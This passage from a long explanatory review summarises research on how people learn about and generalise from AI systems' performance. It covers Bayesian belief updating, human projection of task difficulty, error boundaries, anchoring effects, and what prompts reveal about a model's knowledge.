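Beliefs about the inaccurate AI show how this hinders learning. Out of 12 questions, the AI typically answered three to four correctly on art and cities, about six on video games, and seven or eight on mathematics. In the first round, participants expected similar scores on art, video games and cities. They then lowered their estimates for all four topics, even though their first estimates for video games and mathematics were already too low on average. By the last round, the estimates differed more by topic but were still too close to the AI's overall average.

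Some of this caution is reasonable. Before the last round, participants had seen only three sets of 12 questions per topic, and chance alone can easily move the average score by a point out of 12. A careful observer would therefore keep each topic's estimate fairly close to the overall average. But participants had the same amount of evidence about human partners, so the small number of questions cannot explain why their beliefs about different topics were more closely related for the AI.

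The accurate AI partner was also unusual, because the researchers assembled it from a different model set-up for each topic to give it the strengths and weaknesses of good human players. People who expect a single system to perform more evenly might be right about many real systems. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people are slow to use the topic scores they are shown, but weaker evidence that they misjudge how uneven a single AI usually is.

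### What the age of the models changes

The AI scores came from versions of UnifiedQA and GPT-3, which are far weaker than current language models. Today's leading models would probably answer nearly all of these questions correctly. Someone who now expects an AI to outscore them by three points may be right, or may even be underestimating it, so the experiment's finding that people initially overestimate AI doesn't apply to current models.

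The results on learning depend less on the models' age, because participants judged a partner called an "AI system" from its scores, and a newer system with the same scores would have given them the same evidence. People's starting beliefs may have changed since the experiment, which took place soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. First experiences may also matter. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites research in which people whose first experiences exposed a system's weaknesses later underestimated it.

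### Learning from one answer at a time

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested how people learn from single answers, which is closer to ordinary chatbot use than seeing a score for 12 questions at once. The 240 participants did ten trials in each of three tasks. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw whether the AI was right, and then stated how likely they thought the AI was to be right next time.

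The researchers compared these beliefs with Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. For right and wrong answers, the rule gives:

$$\text{new belief} = \frac{S p_0 + c}{S + c + w}$$

In this equation, *p*₀ is the starting belief, *c* is the number of correct answers seen so far and *w* is the number of wrong ones. *S* is the strength of the starting belief, measured as the number of answers that would carry the same weight. To estimate *S*, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong answer.

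Suppose someone starts the grammar task believing that the AI is right 70% of the time, with a strength of 10, meaning that the belief counts as much as ten trials. They then see three correct answers and seven wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives a new estimate of (7 + 3) / 20, or 50%. The AI's true accuracy is 30%, so even a perfectly rational user would still overestimate it by 20 percentage points after ten trials.

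Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. The person in the example would end at about 60%.

Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. If someone's belief was ten points higher at the end of one task, their starting belief in the next was three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error because the AI's accuracy in one task was unrelated to its accuracy in another. But participants didn't know that, and it is reasonable to expect some connection between the abilities of a single system.

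On average, people moved their beliefs half as far as Bayes' rule required, but this average combines two kinds of response. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data and found that 67.3% of the stated beliefs did not change at all after feedback, while the rest moved about as far as Bayes' rule required. People were more likely to change their answer when the result was further from what they had expected.

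People can revise a belief slightly without changing the answer they report. In the grammar example, a first wrong answer should lower the belief only from 70% to about 64%, and a person who answers in round tens might not report such a small change. But rounding does not explain all the unchanged answers, because some participants gave the same answer throughout all 30 trials of a task. Their average error was about 30 percentage points at both the start and the end of a task. Among people who changed their answer at least once, the average error fell from about 31 points to 21.

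### Learning where a translation is wrong

The trivia players and the participants in Biswas and colleagues' study learned directly whether the AI was right. With longer outputs, users also have to work out which part is wrong. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, using a game about translating spoken French. They recruited 45 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants.

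Each participant worked through 16 passages. They could listen to the French sentences and read an English translation by Whisper, a speech system from 2022. They could then ask for a professional translation of any sentences they thought Whisper had mistranslated. A small language model used the English text to answer a multiple-choice question, so participants could not make up for a bad translation with their own general knowledge.

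A correct answer was worth up to 12 points, but each request for a new translation reduced the reward. In a four-sentence passage, one request left nine points, two left six and four left none. Participants lost six points if they missed a sentence whose mistranslation made the language model answer wrongly. Eleven of the 16 passages contained such a mistake, and the other five needed no changes. The best strategy was therefore to request a new translation only for a sentence with a harmful mistake.

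Han and colleagues measured *regret*, the difference between the best possible score for a passage and the score the participant got. Over the 16 passages, average regret fell and the share of correct answers rose. This is evidence of learning, although some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the scoring rather than understanding Whisper.

How much people improved depended on their French. The researchers classed participants as basic, intermediate or fluent speakers, based on participants' ratings of their own French and a task in which they judged translations. Intermediate speakers improved fastest. Fluent speakers did well from the beginning, so they had less room to improve. Regret rose among basic speakers, who tended to request more translations to avoid the six-point penalty. This gave them some protection against mistakes, but it didn't require a better idea of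 where the mistakes were.

Participants improved mainly at handling incomplete or unnatural English, and mistakes caused by similar sounds or noisy recordings. In their notes after the game, they mentioned unnaturally literal translations most often. Basic and intermediate speakers handled rare words and names comparatively well at the start, and improved little on them. Noticing awkward English is less useful with current chatbots, which usually make their mistakes in fluent English.

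Mistakes related to the topic caused the most regret, and participants improved little on them. Whisper did worse on sports than on science, and most of the passages with harmful mistakes were about sports. Han and colleagues suggest that participants found the topic hard to recognise because the game did not label it. The topic may also have been of limited use in this game, because knowing that Whisper is weak on sports is a reason to check a sports passage but doesn't show which sentence contains a mistake.

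The researchers also gave two-thirds of the participants extra help. Some saw a *transcript* of the French speech, produced by the same system. Others saw *highlights* marking parts of the English translation that a separate program had identified as errors.

| Help | Basic: score | Intermediate: score | Fluent: score | All: score | All: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 | 30.0 | 71.0 | 46.9 | 64.6% |
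| Transcript | 34.0 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 49.8 | 68.0% |
| Highlights | 41.8 | 34.1 | 43.0 | 38.5 | 70.0% |

Highlights led to the most correct answers but the lowest total score. Participants often requested new translations of highlighted sentences, even when the mistakes did not affect the answer. Transcripts helped intermediate speakers most, perhaps because they could see where the system had misheard a word. Fluent speakers scored lower with transcripts than without help, and Han and colleagues suggest that these speakers may have listened less carefully.

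Each combination of fluency and help included only four to seven people, so one or two unusual players could have changed these averages considerably. The help also stayed on the screen throughout the game, so higher scores may show that a transcript helps people find mistakes while they can see it, rather than that it leaves them with a better mental model. Removing the help for the last few passages would have tested whether the improvement lasted without it.

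### Why some mental models shift and others stay fixed

The players in Villareale and colleagues' drawing game learned whether they had beaten the neural network, but not why. The researchers found that six of the ten pairs explained the network mainly using things they already knew, such as how databases work, while the other four mainly used what happened in the game.

Pairs who drew on prior knowledge tended to keep the same basic idea of how the network worked and add detail to it over further rounds. For example, a pair who believed that the network compared their drawing with stored images might later ask what kind of images these were. Pairs who relied on what happened in the game were more likely to decide that the network had additional abilities, or that it processed drawings differently than they had thought.

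Six pairs built on their earlier ideas from match to match, while four mostly responded to what had just happened. Pairs with more ideas did not necessarily understand the network better. The pair who ended up believing that the network was learning their strategies had 11 ideas. Another pair had only four, but developed a more specific account of how the network interpreted a drawing.

Villareale and colleagues describe how the network was trained, so we can check a few of the players' beliefs. Its developers used millions of drawings by people who had played *Quick, Draw!*, a similar game from Google. Two pairs correctly concluded that the network had learned from human drawings. A third pair played a similar number of rounds and won several with very simple drawings, but wrongly concluded that the network used more photorealistic images.

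Players tended to change their minds after losing, as WordBot players did after a strange hint, but a loss shows only that something went wrong. One pair won repeatedly by drawing upside down and concluded that the network could interpret drawings only the right way up. Another pair tried the same trick, lost once, and wondered whether the network had learned it. They could have tested this by repeating the trick several times, but players in a competitive game have more reason to try something that might win.

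Some players also missed evidence that was on the screen the whole time. The game showed a confidence percentage next to the network's guesses, but these players noticed it only in later matches. One of them was the player who came to explain the network's behavior in terms of a confidence meter.

### Why the studies disagree about repetition

The trivia players received feedback on what the researchers asked them to estimate, so a participant could do reasonably well just by remembering the partner's last score in each topic. WordBot players had a harder task, because the survey asked about WordBot's memory, knowledge and types of hint. They could use the target word to make sense of a confusing hint, but they couldn't tell from any single round whether WordBot remembered earlier games.

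More rounds also help less when users cannot connect a bad result to its cause. The translation game scored everyone by the same rules, but people with basic French were less able to compare the English with the original and work out what had gone wrong. Similarly, a player who loses a drawing round cannot look inside the network to see which part of the drawing gave the answer away.

In the trivia experiment, most of the change in people's overall estimates came in the first four to six sets. Gero and colleagues compared five rounds with ten, so they could have missed learning that happened before the fifth round. But a WordBot round involved one target word and a trivia set had 12 questions, so people may have learned at quite different rates in the two studies.

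Even 16 sets were too few for players to learn how able the AI was on individual topics. Trivia players saw each topic only four times, and WordBot players saw very few words on any one topic. People can form a rough idea of a system's overall ability from results on any topic, but to learn its strengths and weaknesses they need evidence from each one. Their expectation that an AI is about equally able at everything makes this harder, because a poor result on one topic also lowers their estimates for the others.

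Ordinary use often provides no feedback of this kind, so experience may not correct a false belief. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what a generative AI would choose in problems about taking risks, waiting for money and sharing it. They overestimated how closely its choices would match their own. People with more experience of generative AI did not make this mistake significantly less. The study compared different people, so it can't show how any one person's beliefs changed. But someone who uses a chatbot to write emails would have little chance to find out how it chooses between a safe payment and a gamble.

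## How do people generalise from the answers they have seen?

Nobody can try a chatbot on every question, so users judge most of its abilities from a few answers. A correct answer about chemistry may raise someone's confidence in what the chatbot knows about biology but leave their opinion of its French unchanged. The trivia players in Kelly and colleagues' study lowered their estimates for other topics because of a bad score in one, even though they saw results for all four. Ordinary users often have no results from the topic they need, so they have to generalise from the answers they have seen.

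### The human generalisation function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule people follow here the *human generalisation function*. Let *f* be a language model and *x* a question. Before seeing any answers, a person gives the model some probability of getting *x* right, written *b*(*x* | *f*). The person then sees how the model answers another question, *x*′, and may revise that probability to *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*). This revised belief is the output of the function, and the change in belief is:

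$$\Delta(x \mid x', f) = b(x \mid x', f) - b(x \mid f)$$

To measure these changes, the researchers surveyed people on Prolific. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its response to a different question, and then estimated again. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions. The questions came from two benchmarks for language models: MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, which supplied 22 tasks in reasoning and similar skills. The full dataset has 18,972 examples from these 79 tasks.

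Most randomly chosen pairs didn't change anyone's beliefs. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would, and favoured those pairs in later rounds of the survey. This gave them more changes to study, but it means the dataset can't be used to estimate how often people generalise in everyday use.

BERT predicted fairly well which pairs of questions would change people's beliefs, with an *AUC* of 0.81. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a pair that changed beliefs above one that did not, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A method given only whether the model had answered *x*′ correctly reached 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. BERT did better using the text of the questions. People therefore generalise in a consistent way that depends on what the questions are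 about. However, the test was made easier by using only pairs that BERT had earlier rated as very likely or very unlikely to change beliefs.

Wrong answers influenced people's expectations more than right ones. For random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that people's expectations would change after a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour did little to change people's expectations for a complex chemistry question, while a wrong answer made a change more likely. One participant explained a response by writing that the model "had a problem with an easy question".

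### How a better model can do worse

In one of the survey's pairs, *x*′ is an economics problem about how much of their income people spend, and *x* is a sum with several negative numbers. People who saw a correct answer to the economics problem became more confident about the sum. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, answered the economics problem correctly but got the sum wrong.

In a hypothetical case, a user saves $1 when a model does a sum correctly and loses $4 when it makes a mistake. They break even if the model has an 80% chance of being right, because the expected gain (0.8 × $1) then equals the expected loss (0.2 × $4). The user initially thinks the model has a 60% chance of getting the sum right, but raises this to 85% after it answers an economics question correctly. They hand over the sum and lose $4. A weaker model would get both questions wrong. Its wrong economics answer lowers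 the user's estimate from 60% to 40%, so they do the sum themselves and lose nothing. The user does worse with the stronger model because its correct economics answer led them to trust it with a sum it got wrong.

In general, a model's performance in use depends on two things:

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

Here *h* is the share of the user's requests that are question *x*, and *t* is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. On a fixed exam, *h* is the same for every model, so a model that correctly answers every question another model does, plus some others, cannot score lower than that model. When users choose the questions, *h* depends on what they believe about the model, so the model that can answer more questions correctly can score lower.

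Vafa and colleagues tested eight models for this effect, using BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer. They gave each model a score for how well those beliefs matched its real answers:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{average of } \; y b + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)}{\text{average of } \; y + \alpha(1-y)}$$

In this formula, *b* is the belief, *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is how many times as much a wrong answer counts as a correct one. A user who weighs answers this way would use the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which was 80% in the example above. The table gives the scores of three models at four such thresholds.

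| Threshold | GPT-4 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. The study concludes that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

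The reversal in these figures is very small. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on questions it got wrong. The scores, which come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, imply that people gave both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of being right on those questions, with a gap of only one or two percentage points. The score also averages over a model's mistakes, so it doesn't reflect the fact that GPT-4 made fewer of them. These results therefore don't show that users would have been safer with Alpaca.

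People's beliefs fit all eight models badly. Someone who always answered "50%" would score 0.5 at every threshold, which is better than the score for any of the models at the three higher thresholds. People were too confident about the questions each model got wrong.

### Do people think that what is hard for humans is hard for AI?

The colour example suggests that people pay attention to how easy a question looks. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) studied this directly in *Human Learning about AI*. They use the term *human projection* for predicting an AI's performance from features that predict human performance, such as how hard a problem is for humans.

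Their theory has two parts. In the first, as in item response theory, the user expects success to depend on the AI's overall ability and the task's difficulty. In the second, the user's idea of how hard a task is for the AI mixes its true difficulty for the AI (δ_A) with its difficulty for people (δ_H):

$$\tilde{\delta}_A = \lambda\,\delta_H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_A$$

The number λ is the degree of projection. At 0 the user correctly judges how hard tasks are for the AI, and at 1 the user assumes they are as hard for the AI as for a person.

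A user who thinks this way will learn most from failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones. To see why, suppose that, in the equation from the trivia experiment, an AI is equally likely to be strong (ability 2) or weak (ability 0). The user sees its answer to an easy problem (difficulty −1) or a hard one (difficulty 3).

| Answer seen | Chance if the AI is able | Chance if it is weak | New belief that it is able |
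|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem, right | 27% | 5% | 85% |
| Easy problem, right | 95% | 73% | 57% |
| Hard problem, wrong | 73% | 95% | 43% |
| Easy problem, wrong | 5% | 27% | 15% |

Able and weak AIs both usually fail hard problems, so a user learns little from a failure on one. An able AI hardly ever fails an easy problem, so a single mistake on one is strong evidence that the AI is weak. This reasoning is correct if the problem is easy for the AI as well as for people. If it only looks easy to people, the user lowers their estimate of the AI's ability far too much.

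To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by how many adults got it wrong. ChatGPT (version 3.5, in August 2023) answered 82% correctly, and it made mistakes about as often on problems people found easy as on problems they found hard.

Participants expected too much of ChatGPT on easy problems and too little on hard ones. When 911 people predicted whether ChatGPT would answer correctly, their average estimate fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest. Their predictions fell by about 3 points for every ten-point increase in the percentage of people who got a problem wrong, compared with about 6.5 points in a separate group who predicted the answers of a random person.

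Predictions for ChatGPT may have dropped less because people thought it was better at mathematics than most humans, not because they projected less onto it. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about humans, predictions for humans fell about as slowly with difficulty as those for ChatGPT.

Seeing a single answer also had the predicted effects. When ChatGPT solved a problem, participants raised their estimate of its performance on another problem, and they raised it more if the solved problem was hard for people. When it failed, they lowered their estimate more if the failed problem was easy for people. The effect of difficulty was about twice as large for successes as for failures.

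Today's leading models would probably solve nearly all of these school problems, so the same predictions would be less wrong on the easy problems and more wrong on the hard ones.

### Does projection change what people use?

To test whether wrong beliefs affect decisions, Dreyfuss and Raux had people delegate each of 60 problems to either an AI or a human, then see whether the one they chose got it right. Humans were right 78% of the time on the 30 easy problems and 23% of the time on the 30 hard ones. The AI was right 66% of the time on both. After these 60 rounds, participants chose who should do ten more problems of each type. The best choice was humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

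Some participants worked with an AI named "Morgan" that had a human-like logo, and others with an AI that the researchers described as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both types of problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The Morgan group also made the best choice less often (55% against 73%).

These percentages are imprecise because the groups had only 59 and 58 people. An earlier, larger sample also showed that fewer people in the black-box group gave the AI everything, but it did not show that more of them made the best choice. The researchers thought that participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they labelled the two types "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. Giving the AI everything was also only slightly worse than the best choice. It would get about 13.2 of the 20 final problems right, compared with 14.4 for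 the best choice and 10.1 for using only humans.

Their field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. About 900 current or expecting parents saw real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood a question. One group saw reasonable mistakes, which a person might have made, and the other saw strange ones. Other parents had rated both kinds as equally useless. In the researchers' example, a parent asks which car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat is a reasonable mistake, and advice on baby food is a strange one. After the strange mistakes, 39% of participants chose to receive a link to Dewey rather than to parenting articles, compared with 49% after the reasonable ones. Few went on to use it, 1.3% after the strange mistakes and 3.3% after the reasonable ones.

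A more recent experiment did not find the same pattern. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, where each success earned them $0.50.

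More mistakes lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one mistake to $0.21 after five. But people bid almost as much after mistakes on easy diagrams ($0.23) as after mistakes on hard ones ($0.25), and the difference was not significant. The researchers planned the study to detect differences of about five cents, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect. Mistakes on easy diagrams did reduce how useful people expected AI to be, as measured by a questionnaire. In an exploratory analysis, they also reduced bids among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, but only when the tool had made five mistakes.

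Anthis and colleagues suggest that a strange pattern of mistakes matters less if users can see it clearly. People rely on calculators, which are nothing like a person, because they know what calculators can do. In this experiment, the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, so the pattern was easy to notice. A participant who noticed it might have bid less on simple diagrams and more on complex ones, and averaging all the bids would hide this. The participants who judged ChatGPT from one answer saw no pattern, so they could only guess from how hard the problem looked.

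### Which mistakes can people learn to predict?

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how the pattern of a system's mistakes affects what users learn. It defines the *error boundary* as the line between cases the system gets right and cases it gets wrong. A user's mental model includes their own version of this line, based on the features they can see.

The experiment was a game in which workers on Mechanical Turk checked objects on an assembly line for defects. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Workers earned 4 cents if they accepted a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents if they accepted a wrong one. They could also press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned them nothing. Because workers could not learn to spot defects themselves, they could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

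Workers earned more when Marvin's error boundary was simple, so that it failed on one type of object, such as red squares, rather than two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because each mistake then had more possible explanations.

Marvin always failed on small circles, but one worker started with a narrower rule. The worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to distrust those too. After another loss on a small red circle, the worker realised that colour made no difference, and played perfectly from about round 45. Other workers could instead form too broad a rule and distrust every small object.

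The researchers also varied how consistent the mistakes were. The "error group" below means the objects on which Marvin tended to fail. The last column follows from the payments.

| Wrong in the error group | Wrong on other objects | Did choices improve? | Average gain from accepting on other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Yes | 4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | Yes | 4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | Yes | 4 cents |
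| 85% | 15% | Hardly | 1 cent |

Workers coped when Marvin was sometimes right where they expected it to fail, although they trusted it less. When it also failed at random on other objects, the share of good choices stayed near half. Bansal and colleagues take this as evidence that people find such error boundaries hard to learn. But workers in that condition also had less reason to use what they had learned. Accepting a recommendation outside the error group earned only 1 cent on average and risked losing 16, so even someone who understood Marvin perfectly might have preferred the button.

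The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, to exclude people who weren't trying. Some of those workers may have tried but failed to learn the boundary, so the results probably make learning look easier than it was.

Language models are likely to resemble the bottom row more than the top one. A mistake can seem random to users because it depends on something they can't see or wouldn't think to look for, such as a small change in wording. Llama-2 70B correctly worked out where one player ended up after a series of position swaps in a football match, then failed on a nearly identical question about another player. A user who saw both answers would struggle to find a rule that explains why only the first was right. Updates can also make a user's accurate mental model out of date. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier finding that a more accurate version of an AI system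 can make a human-AI team perform worse if it introduces mistakes where users had learned to trust the system.

There is still little research on this. *Navigating AI Errors*, a human factors study published in July 2026, notes that few earlier studies had compared different patterns of AI mistakes.

### Do first impressions last?

The order in which users see a system's successes and failures may also affect what they conclude. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) asked people to check whether kitchen staff were following rules, using an AI tool that searched cooking videos for actions and objects. Everyone checked the same rules, but some began with rules the tool handled well and others with rules it handled badly.

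People who saw the tool's strengths first had a more accurate idea of what it could do, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes. People who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes because they relied more on themselves, though they underestimated the tool. A better mental model of the tool's strengths did not lead to better decisions, and may even have encouraged people to stop checking.

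Two larger experiments, with 713 participants in total, found much weaker effects. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (2026), showed people blurred photographs in which a supposed AI had drawn a box around a face. Participants confirmed the box or moved it to the right place. In the first experiment, everyone saw 40 images, and the AI was right on 60% of them. For some participants its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through, and for others it fell from 80% to 40%. The order had a small effect on how closely people's boxes matched the AI's, and no effect on how accurate or trustworthy they thought the AI was. When the change came between two separate sessions, the order did not affect how much they agreed with the AI.

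A difference between the tasks may explain the results. With the photographs, participants had to judge every box and could usually see where the face was. In the kitchen study, they chose what to search for and which videos to watch. Someone with a good first impression could accept the search results and miss the evidence that would have changed their mind. Chatbot users also choose which answers to check, so the kitchen study is probably the better guide to how they behave.

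### Is it reasonable to judge an AI as one would judge a person?

Someone who has seen only a few of an AI's answers has to assume something about the rest, and other people are the obvious comparison for a system that writes essays and solves equations. Dreyfuss and Raux accept this. In their theory, users project because they have only vague information about which tasks are hard for an AI, so they fill the gaps with what people find hard. They don't claim that human difficulty and AI difficulty are unrelated for every model. Where the two are related, projection gives a better first guess than assuming all tasks are equally hard.

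But a method that works for people can work less well for AI. In an additional study, Vafa and colleagues showed participants answers to chemistry and logic questions without saying whether a person or a language model had given them. Participants predicted more accurately whether the next answer would be right when it came from a person. When they were confident that it would be right, it was also right more often if a person had given it. Since participants didn't know whom they were judging, prejudice about AI is unlikely to explain the difference. The study covered only two tasks and 15 human test-takers, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that researchers can make the same mistake if they expect a language model that answers like a person on one task to generalise like a person to related tasks.

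A first guess should also matter less as evidence builds up. In the delegation experiment, participants had 60 chances to see how the AI or a human did, yet a third of the Morgan group still gave the AI the problems that humans did better. A lack of evidence doesn't explain this well, because people in the black-box group had the same opportunities and made that mistake less often. The parents who judged Dewey are easier to defend, because they saw only its failures and had no way of knowing that most of its answers were very useful.

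The harm a wrong guess can do also matters. Projection makes people most confident about tasks that are easy for humans, and they are least likely to check those answers. On the easiest mathematics problems, people gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of being right when its true rate was about 80%. That error is harmless in a pub quiz. But if a mistake does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the user needs a 90% chance of a correct answer to break even, and would hand over a problem they should have done themselves.

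## What can a prompt reveal about what a model knows?

In the experiments on generalisation, researchers chose which answers people saw, but chatbot users choose their own questions. They can write a prompt, called a *probe*, purely to find out what a model knows or can do.

When a chatbot gives the wrong population for a small Swedish town, the user can't tell why from that answer alone. The model may have retained nothing about the town, or it may have retained the number but failed to produce it for this wording. It may also have given the population of the wider municipality because the question was ambiguous.

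### The user's uncertainty and the model's

A user's uncertainty about what a model knows is a state of the user. Response variability is how widely the answers differ when the same prompt is run many times, and it depends on both the model and the prompt. A prompt is ambiguous when it has more than one reasonable reading. One of these can increase while another decreases. For example, a user who sees a chatbot give five different birth dates for one person becomes more certain about what the model knows because the answers vary so much.

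*A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses* (Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) sorts the uncertainty in a model's answers by its source.

| Source | Example | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome variability: the world itself varies | The driving time between two points in Manhattan | Gives a range |
| Model uncertainty: the model lacks the information | Details of a 2024 car, from a model trained in 2023 | Admits the gap, or estimates with a range |
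| Prompt ambiguity: the question has several readings | A car's fuel economy, with no mention of city or highway | Asks which one, or answers both |

Only model uncertainty concerns what the model knows. A good probe therefore has a single, unchanging answer and includes every detail the answer depends on.

Prabhudesai and colleagues also tested whether the source of a model's uncertainty shows in its answers. They asked GPT-3.5 about cars and deliveries and drew 25 separate answers to each question. When they asked for an SUV's cargo space without saying whether the rear seats were up or down, the answers tended to cluster around two numbers. Answers about a fictional vehicle were spread thinly over many numbers, and estimates of delivery times were scattered around a plausible central value. For the length of a well-documented vehicle, nearly all the answers agreed. Asking for 25 guesses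 in a single reply took fewer requests but distinguished the cases poorly, so a user who tries this would do better to start a new chat for each answer. The test covered only four kinds of question on an old model, and real questions often involve more than one source of uncertainty.

### Why a steadier answer is not a sign of knowledge

Adding detail to a prompt usually makes the answers vary less. Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting the Unknown*, give a mathematical account of why. They measure variability by *entropy*:

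$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log_2 p(y \mid x)$$

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of response *y* to prompt *x*. The entropy is 1 bit if a model names Stockholm as Sweden's capital half the time and Gothenburg the other half, and 0 if it always names the same city.

Their theory splits the work into steps. The model takes a task from the prompt, works out the content of a reply, and puts that content into words. Variability can enter in four ways:

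- The prompt leaves part of the task open.
- The model is imperfect at getting from the task to the right content.
- The task has no fixed answer, as with a coin toss.
- The same content can take different wordings.

Zhang, Verma and colleagues prove that entropy falls as the prompt contains more information relevant to the task. For an ideal model with a complete prompt, only the last two sources remain. Because real models are not ideal, the researchers also ran experiments. In one, they took 100 multiple-choice questions from medical exams, deleted more and more of each case description, and sampled 100 answers each time. As the descriptions shrank, accuracy fell and entropy rose. The fairly small Gemma 2 27B did better with the full text than GPT-4o-mini did with up to 80% of it. Adding irrelevant information could make the answers more variable.

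These results are useful to anyone who wants better answers, but less useful for finding out what the model has stored. First, low uncertainty can accompany wrong answers, as Zhang, Verma and colleagues warn. A model that always answers "Gothenburg" has an entropy of 0, just like one that always answers "Stockholm". Second, adding detail changes what the probe tests. A patient's full case history supplies facts that the model would otherwise have to do without, so a better answer shows what the model can do with those facts, rather than any change in what its parameters store.

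### What one answer is worth

Bayes' rule, which served earlier as a standard for how far people should revise their beliefs, also shows how much a single probe can teach. Let *K* mean that the model knows a particular fact. The user starts at 50%. If the model knows the fact, it answers correctly 90% of the time. If it doesn't, it can still be right by luck. After a correct answer, the user's belief should be:

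$$P(K \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid K)\,P(K)}{P(\text{correct} \mid K)\,P(K) + P(\text{correct} \mid \text{not } K)\,P(\text{not } K)}$$

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model knows the answer to a question, and that it answers correctly 90% of the time when it does. If the question has four options, a model that doesn't know the answer will guess correctly 25% of the time, so a correct answer raises the probability that the model knows to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.125), or about 78%. If the question is open and a guess is right only 2% of the time, a correct answer raises it to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.01), or about 98%.

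The table adds wrong answers, and a poor prompt that draws out a known fact only half the time.

| Probe and result | Chance if the model knows | Chance if it doesn't | New belief that it knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, right | 90% | 25% | 78% |
| Four options, wrong | 10% | 75% | 12% |
| Open question, right | 90% | 2% | 98% |
| Open question, wrong | 10% | 98% | 9% |
| Open question, poor prompt, right | 50% | 2% | 96% |
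| Open question, poor prompt, wrong | 50% | 98% | 34% |

A poor prompt hardly weakens the evidence from a right answer, because the model is unlikely to have guessed it. But it makes a wrong answer much less informative, because a model that knows the fact would also fail half the time. A right answer to the poor prompt favours knowledge by odds of 25 to 1, while a wrong one counts against it by only about 2 to 1. Users rarely know how good their prompts are, so on open questions they should usually treat failure as weaker evidence than success. On multiple-choice questions, a model can more easily guess correctly, so a wrong answer to a well-worded question is stronger evidence than a right one.

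All of this assumes that the user can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose the user can't look the answer up, and accepts 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones because both sound plausible. An accepted answer then raises the belief from 50% to only about 54%. The best probes are therefore questions whose answers are hard to guess but which the user already knows or can find elsewhere. Similarly, somebody who doesn't know how a lute differs from a mandolin can learn little about an image generator from its picture of a lute.

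However, people mostly want to ask about things they don't know. A question with a known answer tests the model on one fact, and the user then has to generalise from that result to the question that matters, which is difficult.

### When does a model count as knowing a fact?

Researchers were using prompts to test stored facts before ChatGPT existed. In 2019, Petroni and colleagues gave language models sentences with a word missing, such as a person's place of birth, and checked whether the models could fill the gap. One weakness of this method, which the poor-prompt example above also shows, is that a model can fail on one sentence but complete another about the same fact.

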